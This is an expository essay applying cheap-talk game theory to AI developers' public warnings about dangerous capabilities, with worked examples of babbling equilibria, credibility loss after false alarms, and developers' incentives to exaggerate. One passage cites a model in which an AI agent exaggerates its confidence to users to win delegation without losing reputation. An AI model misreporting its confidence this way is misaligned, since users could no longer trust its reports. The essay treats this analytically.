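# Babbling equilibria and the cost of ignoring AI developers' danger warnings

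## What does it mean for a warning to carry no information?

A babbling equilibrium is a stable state of communication in which a speaker's words have no connection with the facts, and the listener, knowing this, ignores them. The idea comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model, in which a better-informed sender passes a signal to a receiver, whose action determines how both of them fare.

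Companies that develop artificial intelligence are senders of this kind. They sometimes issue danger warnings, which are public statements that a company's own AI model has, or will soon have, a dangerous capability, such as skill at breaking into computer networks or at helping someone make a biological weapon. The developer has usually run tests that outsiders have not seen, so its warning could be worth a great deal. But the developer may also gain from the alarm, so the public has to decide how much the warning is worth. It may be worth nothing at all, and game theory defines exactly what that means.

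### One developer and one public

The developer is the sender, and the public, or a government acting for it, is the receiver. The state, as theorists call it, is whether the model is dangerous. The developer learns the state and sends a message, which may be a warning, a reassurance or silence. The receiver observes the message and chooses an action, either taking precautions or carrying on as before.

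The public starts with some probability of danger, its prior, and after the message it holds a revised probability, its posterior. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, connects the two:

posterior = (prior × chance of a warning if there is danger) ÷ (overall chance of a warning)

To use the rule, the public has to know how often the developer warns when there is danger and how often it warns when there is none. *Algorithmic Cheap Talk* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the receiver knows how the sender's messages depend on the state, but not the state itself. This is a strong assumption for a real public, which has to estimate how a company behaves from a short record, but it keeps the definitions simple.

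To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the prior probability that the danger is real is 2%. Precaution costs 1 and prevents all harm. The public loses 40 if the danger is real and it has taken no precaution. Only the ratio of the loss to the cost of precaution matters, so the units could be billions of dollars or anything else.

Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, advise users of weather forecasts to take precautions when the probability of the event exceeds the cost of precaution divided by the loss it prevents. For the public, precaution costs 1 and prevents a loss of 40, so the threshold for acting is 1/40, or 2.5%. A user with no forecast applies the same test to the base rate, which here is 2%. Without a usable message, the public therefore does nothing, because the expected cost of doing nothing is 0.02 × 40 = 0.8, less than the cost of precaution. Any message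 that raised the public's belief by more than half a percentage point would lead it to act.

The last concept is equilibrium, a pair of strategies, one for each party, that neither wants to change given the other's. Theorists use a version called perfect Bayesian equilibrium here, and Wolitzky (2024) lists its three conditions in *Lecture 4*, part of an MIT course. Each message the developer sends must serve it at least as well as any other, given how the public responds. Each action the public takes must be its best option, given its posterior. The posterior must follow from Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies.

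### Cheap talk, and why babbling is always an equilibrium

In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) define cheap talk as messages that are costless, nonbinding and unverifiable. A danger warning in an interview or a blog post comes close to this definition. A developer goes beyond cheap talk when it holds back a product, which is costly, or opens its test records to outsiders, which lets them check the warning.

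Cheap talk can still be useful. Farrell and Rabin imagine a job applicant, Sally, who knows her own ability, and an employer, Rayco, which does not. If Sally would be miserable in a job that did not suit her, she has no reason to lie, and Rayco can place her correctly based on what she says. The particular words hardly matter, because her message is informative as long as it varies with her ability and Rayco knows the code. She could say "swordfish" for high ability and "sauerkraut" for low.

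A developer whose interests matched the public's would be in Sally's position. It could warn if, and only if, there was danger. The public would then put the probability of danger at 100% after a warning and zero after silence, and act accordingly. This is an informative equilibrium, meaning that messages depend on the facts and change the receiver's beliefs. Messages in an informative equilibrium can also be vague. In Sobel and Crawford's model, the sender reports only which of several broad ranges contains the truth, much as a developer might say only that risk is "elevated".

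The same game has another equilibrium, and proving it takes only a few lines.

Suppose the public ignores whatever the developer says, so its belief stays at 2% and it does nothing. Every message then brings the developer the same result, because sending a message doesn't itself affect the developer's payoff and the public treats all messages alike. The developer has no reason to prefer a true message to a false one, so it may as well warn every time or toss a coin.

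Suppose, on the other side, that the developer warns with the same probability q whether or not there is danger. Bayes' rule gives

posterior = 0.02q ÷ (0.02q + 0.98q) = 0.02

The q cancels, so the warning leaves the public's estimate at 2%, below the threshold, and doing nothing is the right choice. Given the other's habit, neither party gains by changing its own. The argument doesn't depend on the particular figures or on what the developer wants. Farrell and Rabin make it in words and conclude that "it is always consistent with rationality to treat cheap talk as meaningless".

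If a developer always sends a warning, Bayes' rule can't determine what the receiver should believe after any other message, because it would require dividing by that message's probability, which is zero. Babichenko and colleagues deal with this by letting the receiver interpret an unfamiliar message as it would a familiar one, so the developer gains nothing by sending something new.

The proof relies on the assumption of cheap talk in two places. If developers were fined for false warnings, they would no longer be indifferent between messages, even if the audience ignored every message. And if developers could issue only warnings they had proved, a warning could never occur without danger, so q could not be the same in both states. Wolitzky uses this second condition to distinguish cheap talk from "hard" information. In cheap talk, the messages available to the sender do not depend on the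 state.

That babbling is always possible does not make it likely. Whether an informative equilibrium exists alongside it depends on the developer's motives.

### What babbling is not

A babbling developer's warning can be true even though it carries no information. Suppose a developer issues a danger warning with every model it releases, and 2% of those warnings are true, as in the running example. When a warning is true, the developer may have test results showing the danger and may be sincere. The public still puts the chance of danger at 2%, so it does nothing and loses 40. Its reasoning was sound, because the developer would have issued the same warning for a safe model.

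The philosopher Harry Frankfurt made a similar point about bullshit, his term for speech produced without concern for the truth. Such speech "need not be false", as he is quoted in The New Republic's review, *On Bullshit*. But Frankfurt's speaker does not care about the truth, whereas a babbling developer may care a good deal and have found that true and false statements get the same response. The developer may also not know the truth. *Bayesian Bullshit* (2024) adds to the cheap-talk model a sender who may be uninformed and whose messages act as noise on those of an informed sender. A developer that had barely tested its model would be such a sender.

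Babbling also differs from successful lying. In *Lying and Deception in Games*, Sobel (2019) counts a statement as a lie if the speaker believes it to be false, however the audience interprets it. Sobel counts a message as deceptive only if it leaves the listener further from the truth than some other available message would have. The developer that warns with every model lies 98% of the time but deceives nobody, because no other message would have changed the public's beliefs either. If a developer instead warns whenever there is danger and in half of the cases where there is none, its warnings raise the posterior probability of danger to 0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.49), about 3.9%, and the public takes precautions that are usually unnecessary. Its false warnings deceive the public, which is possible only because its warnings as a whole carry some information.

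Babbling is also different from silence. A babbling developer may issue many warnings, and silence can be informative. If a developer warned in half of all dangerous cases and never otherwise, the public would lower its probability of danger from 2% to about 1% when it heard no warning. Under babbling, the public's probability stays at 2% whether or not the developer warns.

Distrust of a particular speaker is harder to distinguish from babbling because the two often occur together. Distrust is an opinion about a person or company, the opposite of credibility, which is the receiver's probability that the sender is honest. Babbling is a pattern of speech and response between two parties, so in equilibrium Rayco can ignore Sally without doubting her motives. A speaker whom nobody trusts may also still be informative. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*,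 observe that a systematic liar, unlike a source that answers at random, "still has a lawful relationship with the truth". If a developer warned only when its model was safe, a public that knew this could take every warning as a sign that the model was safe.

Alarm fatigue also differs from babbling. Hospital staff who work among constantly sounding monitors come to respond late, turn the volume down or switch alarms off. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* (Michels, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025), a review of 32 publications, describes this as a gradual desensitization that comes from repeated exposure to frequent or non-actionable alarms. Too many true alarms can cause it as well as false ones. (The review uses "crying wolf" for the narrower case in which false alarms breed distrust.) Fatigue changes how the listener responds, but the alarm on a heart monitor still depends on the patient's heart.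 A tired nurse who misses it therefore loses useful information, whereas the public loses none by ignoring a babbling developer. Babbling also doesn't need repetition, since the proof above works for the first warning anyone issues.

### Discounting and ignoring

Most people who doubt a warning discount it. They still raise the probability they assign to the danger, but by less than if they trusted the warning, whereas someone who ignores it doesn't change that probability at all. Sobel's example of discounting is the inflated letter of recommendation. A reader who knows that such letters are usually inflated adjusts for it and ends up with an accurate belief.

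A model by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, which Merdes and colleagues analyse, puts numbers on the difference. The source is either perfectly reliable or a randomizer, whose reports have nothing to do with the facts, and the receiver does not know which. Let the randomizer warn half the time, and write r for the developer's credibility. A warning then has probability r + (1 − r)/2 if there is danger and (1 − r)/2 if there is none. With the 2% prior, Bayes' rule gives these results:

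| Developer's credibility | Posterior after a warning | What the public does |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | Takes precautions |
| 50% | 5.8% | Takes precautions |
| 20% | 3.0% | Takes precautions |
| 10% | 2.4% | Nothing |
| 0% | 2.0% | Nothing |

Acting on the warning becomes the better choice when the developer's credibility reaches about 11%. The public should therefore act even if it thinks the developer is probably a randomizer, as long as it sees a modest chance that the developer is reliable. Merdes and colleagues grant that the coin toss is a crude stand-in for a source whose workings the listener knows almost nothing about. A developer that profited from alarm would warn more than half the time, and every figure between the table's top and bottom rows would be lower.

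In both of the last two rows, the public hears a warning and carries on. But at 10% credibility, the warning raises its belief from 2% to 2.4%. If a second developer, equally doubted and with separate evidence, issued the same warning, that belief would rise to 3.0% and the public would take precautions. At zero credibility, a hundred such warnings would leave it at 2%. A public that doesn't act on a warning may therefore still have learned something from it, so inaction alone is poor evidence that developers' warnings have become babble.

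## When do a developer's warnings collapse into babbling?

Babbling is possible whatever the developer wants, but whether warnings can also be informative depends on what the developer gains and loses when the public believes them.

If the public responds to a warning by taking precautions, such as restricting the model's release, the developer gains g from attention, a higher valuation for a company whose product seems so powerful, and perhaps rules that burden its rivals more than itself. It also loses k through delay and lost sales. If the danger is real, precautions also spare the developer a harm d, such as the lawsuits and lost customers that would follow a disaster. Precautions are therefore worth g − k to a developer whose model is safe and g − k + d to one whose model is dangerous. Assume for now that the public knows all three values and lacks only the developer's test results.

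The table sets g at 3 and d at 5, in the developer's own units, and varies k. The public's figures stay as they were.

| Developer's cost of precautions (k) | Worth of precautions if the model is safe (g − k) | Worth if it is dangerous (g − k + d) | Possible equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +1 | +6 | Babbling only |
| 6 | −3 | +2 | Babbling or truthful warning |
| 9 | −6 | −1 | Babbling only |

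### Three cases

When k is 2, the developer wants precautions whether or not its model is dangerous. If the public acted on its warnings, a developer with a safe model would also warn, for a net gain of 1. The public would then hear warnings in both cases, and its posterior probability of danger would drop back to 2%.

A subtler code doesn't help. The developer always wants the public to take precautions, so if one message made that more likely than another, the developer would send it whether the model was safe or dangerous. The public would then be equally likely to take precautions in either case, and the danger would be real only 2% of the times the public took them. But the public takes precautions only when the probability of danger is at least 2.5%, so in equilibrium it never takes them.

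The developer could still move the public's belief a little, perhaps down to 1% with one message and up to 2.4% with another, because neither message leads to action and the developer doesn't care which it sends. Kamada and Siththaranjan (2025), in *When Can Communication Be Informative?*, count this as babbling too, since they define babbling by the receiver's action. For a public with a single decision to make, these small shifts in belief have no practical effect.

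When k is 6, a developer with a safe model loses 3 from precautions. A developer with a dangerous model also loses 3 but avoids a harm of 5. If the public believes warnings, the developer will therefore warn if and only if its model is dangerous. The public is then right to believe the warnings, so truthful warning is an equilibrium.

Babbling is also an equilibrium, and the payoffs alone don't determine which of the two will occur. Theorists have tried to solve this problem by adding conditions. Both the developer and the public would prefer truthful warnings. The developer's expected loss is 0.02 × 3 = 0.06 with truthful warnings and 0.02 × 5 = 0.1 with babbling. Kamada and Siththaranjan prove that when the receiver has only two actions, the two parties never rank a pair of equilibria in opposite ways.

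At k = 6, any warning that influences the public is completely accurate, because a developer with a safe model always prefers the message less likely to bring precautions, while a developer with a dangerous model always prefers the one more likely to bring them.

When k is 9, the developer loses 5 from the disaster and a net 6 from precautions, so it prefers the disaster. Even after alarming test results, it would never send a warning that the public would act on, and it would send any reassurance that would prevent precautions. The public therefore learns nothing from its messages, and its belief stays at the prior of 2%. This time babbling suits the developer, because the public takes no precautions at 2%. If the prior were 3%, the public would take precautions without any message, and no reassurance from this developer could stop it.

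### What a costly warning proves

Truthful warning is thus possible only when k lies between g and g + d. At the boundaries the developer is indifferent in one state, and those cases should be given little weight. The lower limit matters most for judging an alarm, because a warning can inform the public only if a developer whose model is safe would lose if the public believed the warning.

Whether a developer's warning about its own product is credible depends on the warning's cost to the developer net of the gain, though people often infer sincerity from the cost alone. At k = 2, the developer visibly loses sales when the public takes fright, but it gains more than it loses and would say the same about a harmless model. The cost can also be too high. At k = 9, a warning would certainly be against the developer's interest, so the public won't hear one it would believe.

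So far the developer has received g only if the public acts, but it may also get some reward, h, from the headline itself, however the public responds. Lying may also bring a loss, c, from a guilty conscience or from employees who resign. With these added, the warning is no longer strictly cheap talk, and a developer with a safe model stays quiet only if k + c is greater than g + h. With k at 2 and no reward for the headline, a loss from lying above 1 would be enough to make truthful warning possible.

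Chung and Harbaugh found evidence of such costs in an experiment on biased recommendations, where most subjects showed some limited aversion to lying. They also found that making an adviser's incentives transparent can improve communication, though it doesn't ensure unbiased advice. A company under competitive pressure may not share the subjects' aversion to lying, and we would need evidence about real developers' motives to tell which of the three cases they fit.

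### Partial agreement

The three cases follow from a general result. Kamada and Siththaranjan study games with any finite number of states in which the receiver chooses between two actions. They call preferences aligned if both sides want the action in at least one state and both want to do without it in at least one other. Unless preferences are aligned, no informative equilibrium exists, whatever the prior or the size of the payoffs. Preferences are not aligned at k = 2, where the parties never agree on doing nothing, or at k = 9, where they never agree on precautions. At k = 6, they agree in every state, which guarantees an informative equilibrium.

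With more than two kinds of model, the parties may agree about some and disagree about others. Suppose some harmless models are impressive enough that an alarm about them works as advertising, so g exceeds k. For other harmless models k exceeds g, and for dangerous models k is less than g + d. If the public listens, the developer will warn about the dangerous models and the impressive harmless ones, and say nothing about the rest.

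Whether the public should listen to a warning depends on how common the impressive models are. If they make up 30% of all models, a warning raises the probability of danger to 0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.30), or about 6%, and the public takes precautions. The warnings are badly inflated but still useful. At 80%, a warning raises the probability to only 2.4%, and the public does nothing. Warnings lose all influence once the share of impressive models passes 78%. This fits Kamada and Siththaranjan's general finding that, when agreement is incomplete, an informative equilibrium exists for some payoffs but not for others.

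The same calculation applies when the public is unsure of the developer's motives. The listener hears the same false warning whether a harmless model happens to be worth advertising or the developer happens to want attention.

### Degrees of danger

Danger and precaution can also be matters of degree. Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied this kind of setting, and most later work uses a simple version of it, which *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) sets out with numbers. Applied to a danger warning, this version assumes that the level of danger, θ, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The public wants the level of precaution, a, to equal θ, and loses (a − θ)². The developer wants a to be higher than θ by b, its bias, and loses (a − θ − b)².

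Even a small bias prevents a developer from credibly reporting the exact danger it sees. If the public took every figure at face value, a developer with a bias of 0.1 that saw a danger of 0.3 would report 0.4. The public would learn to subtract 0.1, the developer would add more, and so on.

Broad ranges can survive. Suppose the developer says only "low" or "high", with the dividing line at x. The public responds to each word with the midpoint of its range, which is x/2 for "low" and (1 + x)/2 for "high". A developer that finds the danger exactly at the line must be indifferent between the two words, so the level it wants, x + b, has to lie halfway between the two responses:

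x + b = (1 + 2x) ÷ 4, and therefore x = (1 − 4b) ÷ 2

With a bias of 0.1, the line between "low" and "high" falls at 0.3, and the public responds to "low" with precautions of 0.15 and to "high" with 0.65. A developer that sees a danger of 0.2 would like precautions of 0.3. Since 0.15 is closer to that than 0.65 is, it truthfully says "low". If it could exaggerate slightly it would, but with only two messages it can't.

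As the bias grows, the line moves down until it reaches zero at b = 1/4. The "low" range then disappears, and babbling is the only equilibrium. A smaller bias allows more ranges. Wolitzky derives the rule that each range must be 4b longer than the one below it, so a developer biased towards alarm is least precise about the gravest dangers. Under this rule, three ranges fit at a bias of 0.05, with lengths of about 0.13, 0.33 and 0.53, and seven fit at 0.01.

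Sobel and Crawford proved that every equilibrium takes this form of ranges under much weaker assumptions than these, and that, under some further conditions, more information gets through as the two sides' preferences come closer. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the proof that such equilibria exist and supplied a correct version. The theorem stands.)

The threshold of 1/4 doesn't apply to a yes-or-no warning. Suppose preferences are the same, but the public can choose only between light precautions of 0.2 and full precautions of 1. The public prefers full precautions when it expects a danger above the midpoint, 0.6. A developer with a bias of 0.3 wants them whenever the danger is above 0.3. If it warns in exactly those cases, the average danger behind a warning is 0.65, so the public acts. The public learns something from this warning, though it could learn nothing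 from the same developer if every level of precaution were available. The developer has less room to exaggerate when it can ask for only one thing. Once the bias passes 0.4, the average danger behind a warning falls below 0.6, and the public ignores it.

In both versions, warnings remain informative because the biased developer still dislikes an extreme response to a trivial danger. The developer with k = 2 does not dislike such a response, so no small adjustment to its incentives will make its warnings informative.

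Blume and colleagues show that random errors in transmission can allow some communication in the graded game at biases between 1/4 and 1/2. The listener can't be sure that the sender meant to send an alarming message, so it responds less sharply, and the sender has less to gain or lose from its choice of message. Errors don't change the outcome for the k = 2 developer's yes-or-no warning. In both states, the developer would still choose whichever message was most likely to bring precautions, and the public would still have no reason to act.

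### Developers with no stake in the truth

If d is zero, the developer cares about what the public does but not about whether the danger is real. Economists call such preferences state-independent, and Lipnowski and Ravid (2020), in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, give salespeople, politicians and lawyers as examples. The gap between g and g + d closes, so a yes-or-no warning can be truthful only if g exactly equals k, and then only because the developer doesn't mind what the public does. Chakraborty and Harbaugh note that state-independent preferences permit no communication when the expert's information has a single dimension.

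They found that two dimensions are enough. In one of their examples, which Wolitzky works through, a seller has two goods, knows what each is worth to the buyer, and wants to sell either one. The buyer wouldn't believe a claim that both are excellent, but the seller can credibly say which is better because it earns the same from either sale. If the values of the two goods and of the buyer's alternative are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, naming the better one raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3, and the buyer gains too.

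A developer that always wants an alarm could do something similar. Suppose its model may be dangerous because it can break into computer networks or because it can help someone make a biological weapon. Each danger has a probability of 2%, and the two never occur together. Precautions against each danger cost the public as much and save it as much as before, so without a message the public takes none. If the developer names the real danger when there is one and tosses a coin to choose when there is none, it names each danger half the time. The probability of the named danger then rises to 0.02 ÷ 0.5 = 4%, and the public takes precautions against that danger alone. The developer always gets its alarm, so it has no reason to name the wrong danger. The public learns which danger is more likely, though it learns nothing about whether the model is dangerous.

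The example depends on the developer valuing the two alarms equally. Lipnowski and Ravid give an example with unequal values. A think tank advises a lawmaker who can pass reform 1, pass reform 2 or do nothing. One reform is good and the other is bad, and each is equally likely to be the good one. The lawmaker passes a reform only if it has at least a 3/4 chance of being good. The think tank values reform 2 at 2, reform 1 at 1 and inaction at 0, whichever reform is good.

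If the lawmaker fully trusted the think tank, it would always recommend reform 2. So it has to make that recommendation less convincing, by giving it whenever reform 2 is good and also a third of the time when it is bad. A lawmaker who hears "reform 2" then puts the chance that it is good at 3/4, is indifferent about passing it, and does so half the time. The recommendation is therefore worth 1 to the think tank on average, the same as recommending reform 1, which always succeeds. Lipnowski and Ravid's general point is that such a sender gains credibility by making the messages that serve it best less informative.

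A developer can't make this kind of trade with a yes-or-no danger warning. The developer prefers one response to the other, so weakening the warning can't make the two equally attractive without making the warning useless.

That hurts the developer as well, and Lipnowski and Ravid's comparison with a sender that can commit itself in advance shows how much. Suppose the developer with k = 2 could bind itself to warn whenever there is danger and in just under 80% of the cases where there is none. A warning would then raise the probability of danger to 2.5%, just enough for the public to act, and the developer would get its precautions 80% of the time. The public would be no better off, since it would expect to spend 0.8 on precautions, the same amount it now expects to lose from the danger. Without a binding rule, the developer would also warn in the remaining safe cases, and so it gets no precautions.

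### How fragile is indifference?

The seller and the think tank inform their listeners only because they are exactly indifferent between messages, which is a strong assumption. Barton (2025), in *Robust Communication*, proves that if the sender doesn't care about the state and its preferences are even slightly private, it can't persuade the receiver to do anything the prior wouldn't already justify. Steg, Garashli and colleagues (2024), in *Robust equilibria in cheap-talk games with fairly transparent motives*, report an earlier proof that slight uncertainty about the sender's preferences eliminates every informative equilibrium in Chakraborty and Harbaugh's games.

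Suppose the developer privately expects slightly more publicity from warning about one of the two dangers, and the public can't tell which one. The developer will name that danger whatever its tests found, so the public learns nothing about either danger from the warning. The public's estimate of each danger's probability stays at 2%, and it goes back to doing nothing.

Other small changes do less damage. Steg and colleagues let the sender care slightly about the state but assume that the receiver knows the sender's preferences. With two states, some informative equilibria disappear, but the sender can still reach its best original payoff. The think tank's payoff could originally be anything from 0 to 1, and now only 0 and 1 remain possible. *Informationally Robust Cheap-Talk* (2023) instead gives the receiver a little private information. The sender's best equilibrium then survives if it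 reveals nothing or if it sometimes reveals a state completely. The think tank's best equilibrium survives because the think tank recommends reform 1 only when that reform is good, so this recommendation reveals the state.

Barton treats the fragile equilibria as approximations to what happens when a sender cares slightly about the facts, as a salesperson with some sympathy for the buyer might. A developer that would suffer from a disaster is in that position. If naming the right danger would spare it a harm d larger than its private preference for one alarm over the other, it will name the real danger when there is one. The public can again put the probability of the named danger at 4%, provided it thinks the private preference is equally likely to go either way. But Barton finds that empathy can also hinder communication, for instance when an insurance broker recommends policies with successively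 wider cover.

A bigger stake in avoiding disaster can make only some developers truthful about whether a model is dangerous at all. Raising d from 5 to 7 would make the developer with k = 9 truthful, because it would then want precautions against a real danger. No increase in d would make the developer with k = 2 truthful, because it gives false warnings when the model is safe and there is no disaster to avoid. Only a smaller gain from alarm or a larger cost of alarm would stop those warnings.

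## How does babbling set in, and why does it last?

The public rarely knows what a developer stands to gain from a warning, so it has to judge from the developer's record. Every warning adds to that record, so even a developer that is always honest can start with an attentive audience and lose it.

### What one false alarm does

Suppose there are two kinds of developer. An honest developer always warns of a real danger, but because its tests are imperfect, it also gives a false alarm in 10% of the cases where its model is safe. A strategic developer, like the one with k = 2, gains from an alarm whatever its tests show, so it warns every time. As before, r is the developer's credibility.

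A dangerous model always brings a warning. A safe one brings a warning with probability 0.1r + (1 − r), which is 1 − 0.9r. With the 2% prior,

posterior = 0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.98 × (1 − 0.9r))

The posterior reaches the action threshold of 2.5% when r is about 22.7%. If r is lower, the public does better to ignore the warning.

A developer that starts at 50% is well above the line. Its first warning raises the probability of danger to 3.6%, and the public takes precautions. Then the model turns out to be safe. An honest developer would have made this mistake one time in ten and a strategic one every time, so credibility falls to

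(0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) = 9.1%

The next warning raises the probability of danger only to 2.2%. The public does nothing, and it loses 40 if the danger is real this time.

Honesty does little to keep the public heeding a developer's warnings, because dangerous models are rare. Out of 1,000 models, 20 are dangerous and 980 are safe, and an honest developer gives 20 true warnings and 98 false alarms. If the public were sure the developer was honest, it should still act on a warning, since a 17% chance of danger is far above the threshold. But if the public starts out 50% sure and the developer's first model sets off a warning, the public will probably stop heeding its warnings at once. The public has to start out about 75% sure to keep heeding warnings after one false alarm, and about 97% sure to do so after two.

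Other events change credibility too:

| Event | Credibility if it was 50% | Credibility if it was 9.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Warning, and the model proves safe | 9.1% | 1.0% |
| Warning, and nobody learns the truth | 10.6% | 1.2% |
| Warning, and the danger proves real | 50% | 9.1% |
| No warning | 100% | 100% |

Most of the damage to a developer's credibility comes from the warning itself. A strategic developer warns more than eight times as often as an honest one, so a warning is evidence that the developer is strategic. Proof that the danger was real only restores credibility to its level before the warning, because a strategic developer would have given the same warning.

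The last row is too optimistic. If a single quiet release earned complete trust, a strategic developer would keep quiet once and raise the alarm afterwards. A model that accounts for this has to let the sender think ahead.

### Building credibility and spending it

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) studies someone who must decide whether to trust another person whose motives are uncertain. Reliable behaviour builds trust, so even someone with bad motives may behave reliably until they can gain more by exploiting that trust than by keeping it.

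*An Experiment on Deception, Reputation and Trust* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2016) describes a game of this kind with 20 rounds. In each round the truth is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The sender knows the truth and reports 0 or 1. The receiver then picks any number from 0 to 1, does worse the further that number is from the truth, and learns whether the report was true. A benevolent sender always tells the truth, while a malevolent one wants the receiver to be as wrong as possible. The fifth round counts five or ten times as much as the others.

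The first lie exposes the sender as malevolent. From then on the two parties babble, meaning the sender tells the truth half the time and the receiver picks 1/2 regardless of the message. A malevolent sender can therefore exploit the receiver's trust only once, and has to choose when.

The trade-off is easiest to see with just two rounds, the second counting five times as much as the first, and an even chance that the sender is benevolent. Let p be the probability that a malevolent sender lies in the first round. The receiver moves its choice away from the report by d, the probability that the report is a lie. In the first round d₁ = p/2. After a true first report, d₂ = (1 − p)/(2 − p), because a malevolent sender that has waited will certainly lie in the second round. A lie earns the sender (1 − d)², a true report earns it d², and a round of babbling earns it 1/4. In equilibrium it is indifferent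 between lying at once and waiting:

(1 − d₁)² + 5 × 1/4 = d₁² + 5 × (1 − d₂)²

The solution is p = 0.37, so the malevolent sender tells the truth 63% of the time in the minor round. If the second round counts ten times as much, that rises to 75%. The higher the later stakes, the less a truthful record on small matters says about the sender's motives. (Ettinger and Jehiel's human senders built up trust and then betrayed it in the key round more often than the theory allows, and it paid.)

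A developer's false alarm is weaker evidence of dishonesty than a lie in this game, because honest developers make mistakes and the game's benevolent senders never do. But dishonest senders can exploit tolerance for mistakes. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, model an AI agent that tells a user how confident it is about a task before the user decides whether to delegate it. They prove that fully honest reporting is not an equilibrium. If the user expected every agent to be honest, it would blame each failure on bad luck, so an agent could exaggerate without harming its reputation. A developer with 100% credibility could do the same, because no number of false alarms would lower that figure.

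### Authorities that adjust to their reputation

Senders that don't profit from alarm can also lose credibility. *Optimal Credible Warnings* (Akakpo, Boucher and Boucher, 2018) models an authority that issues flood warnings to a population unsure how far to trust them. The population revises its opinion after each false alert and each missed flood. In the model, an authority with low credibility issues warnings at lower probabilities of flooding.

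This could feed on itself, since warnings at lower probabilities bring more false alerts. In the model, when the authority's forecasts include unrealistic extreme scenarios, the economy may remain stuck with many false alerts and poor credibility, even if no one lies. A developer acting in good faith could end up in the same state if its tests gave weight to far-fetched worst cases.

*Warning Against Recurring Risks* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Its sender is a public agency that learns early about recurring threats and wants a stakeholder to act in advance. The World Health Organization is the motivating example. The agency's reputation is how accurate the stakeholder believes its information to be. An agency with a low reputation plays down threats to protect its future standing, while one with a high reputation sometimes exaggerates them, and does so more as its reputation falls.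 Only an agency with a middling reputation discloses everything it knows.

A doubted authority warns too much in one model and too little in the other, so we can't predict from theory alone which mistake a doubted developer would make. In both, the authority's concern for its reputation affects when it warns, and the public has to allow for that when it interprets a warning or the absence of one.

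### Opponents who can wait

Some of the best-known reasoning about lost credibility involves an attacker who also hears the warning. Bakshi and Pinker (2018), in *Public Warnings in Counterterrorism Operations*, analyse a game between a government and a terrorist. The government warns, the public becomes alert, and the terrorist puts off the attack. When no attack comes, people mistake the successful warning for a false alarm and respond less to the next one, which is the cry-wolf effect.

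In equilibrium, the prospect of false alarms leads either to long stretches of continuous warning or to more attacks at lower warning levels. Bakshi and Pinker recommend that governments decide separately whether to warn the public and whether to deploy security forces. They also find that a terrorist who is more ready to strike may attack less often, and that a higher cost of issuing warnings can make them more frequent.

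*Crying about a strategic wolf* (Kolb and Conitzer, 2020) adds an expert who may exaggerate. In each period, the expert receives an imperfect private signal of whether an attack is feasible and wants to warn a decision maker without using up the credibility needed for later warnings. The adversary can undermine that credibility by delaying an attack, which makes more warnings look false. But this also gives the expert a reason to exaggerate less. Kolb and Conitzer show that delay can, on net, bring the expert's incentives closer to the decision maker's and leave both better off. Sometimes both also gain from the expert's ability to exaggerate, because exaggeration can prompt more defence and more delay.

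These results depend on an enemy who chooses when to attack, but a model's capabilities don't depend on that choice. If a model can break into computer networks this month, it can still do so next month, and testers can confirm that even if no attack follows. The cycle of warning, postponed attack and lost trust therefore doesn't apply to a developer's statement about what its model can do. It may apply to a prediction that criminals are about to use the model, because criminals can wait for defences to relax. If a developer combines the two statements, people may judge both by whether an attack follows, which is a suitable test only for the prediction.

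The credibility calculation, Sobel's theory and the flood model need no adversary, so they apply more directly.

### Why neither side can end it alone

Because babbling is an equilibrium, neither side gains by changing its behavior alone. A developer may decide to warn only when its tests show danger, but the public can't see that decision and keeps ignoring its warnings, so no developer can make warnings meaningful again on its own.

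That argument holds for one exchange, or for a public with no memory. Over many releases, the public could compare warnings with outcomes and notice that the developer had changed. It would learn this slowly from true warnings, though, because at a 2% chance of danger, only one model in 50 is dangerous on average.

Restraint should show up sooner, because most models are safe. But it is a weak signal of honesty once the public ignores warnings. A strategic developer with k = 2 that stays quiet about a safe model gives up a gain of 1 if the public still believes warnings, but gives up nothing if the public ignores them, so it can then imitate an honest developer without losing anything.

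Restraint still earns some trust when the public ignores warnings. Suppose a developer's credibility is 9.1%, and strategic developers warn equally often whether or not there is danger. The public is right to ignore warnings only if strategic developers warn at least 34% of the time. If they warned less often, a large enough share of the warnings would come from honest developers that the public should act on them. So strategic developers stay quiet about at most 66% of safe models, while honest ones stay quiet about 90%. Each quiet release of a model that proves safe therefore raises credibility, in this case from 9.1% to at least 12%.

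The gain can be much larger. In Arghal and colleagues' game, when every strategic agent claims high confidence, an agent that admits low confidence proves its honesty, and the user is certain to delegate to it in the next period. A developer whose rivals always raised the alarm could stand out in the same way by reporting that a model was safe. The effect weakens as rivals copy the developer. It also depends on the audience keeping records, and people who have stopped following a company's announcements won't notice when it doesn't issue a warning. A published safe result is easier to notice than silence, but a company with a product to sell also has commercial reasons to publish one.

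### Precautions that hide the truth

A successful precaution prevents the harm that would have proved the warning right. A forecaster interviewed for *Good intentions, unintended consequences* (2024) recalled a predicted epidemic that never developed after the authorities vaccinated much of the population. According to PrepareCenter's briefing note on disaster warnings, *False alarms and near misses* (2023), the public can mistake a near miss for a false alarm, and vice versa.

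David Maxwell, a retired US Army colonel, objected to this kind of mistake in a commentary for War on the Rocks. Critics had accused the US government of crying wolf over a terrorist threat because no attack followed, and Maxwell replied that the warnings may have helped prevent one. The reply is reasonable, but a government that had invented the threat could have made it too. No attack happens in either case, so we can't tell from its absence whether the threat was real.

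A developer can lose credibility even if the public makes no mistake. If its credibility starts at 50%, it stays at 50% after a true warning that everyone can verify. If precautions prevent all harm and nobody ever learns whether the danger was real, its credibility falls to 10.6%, and the public ignores its next warning. If the public misreads the calm as proof of a false alarm, the result is only slightly lower, at 9.1%. Teaching people that a quiet outcome proves nothing would therefore do little for the developer, which needs some way to show that the danger was real.

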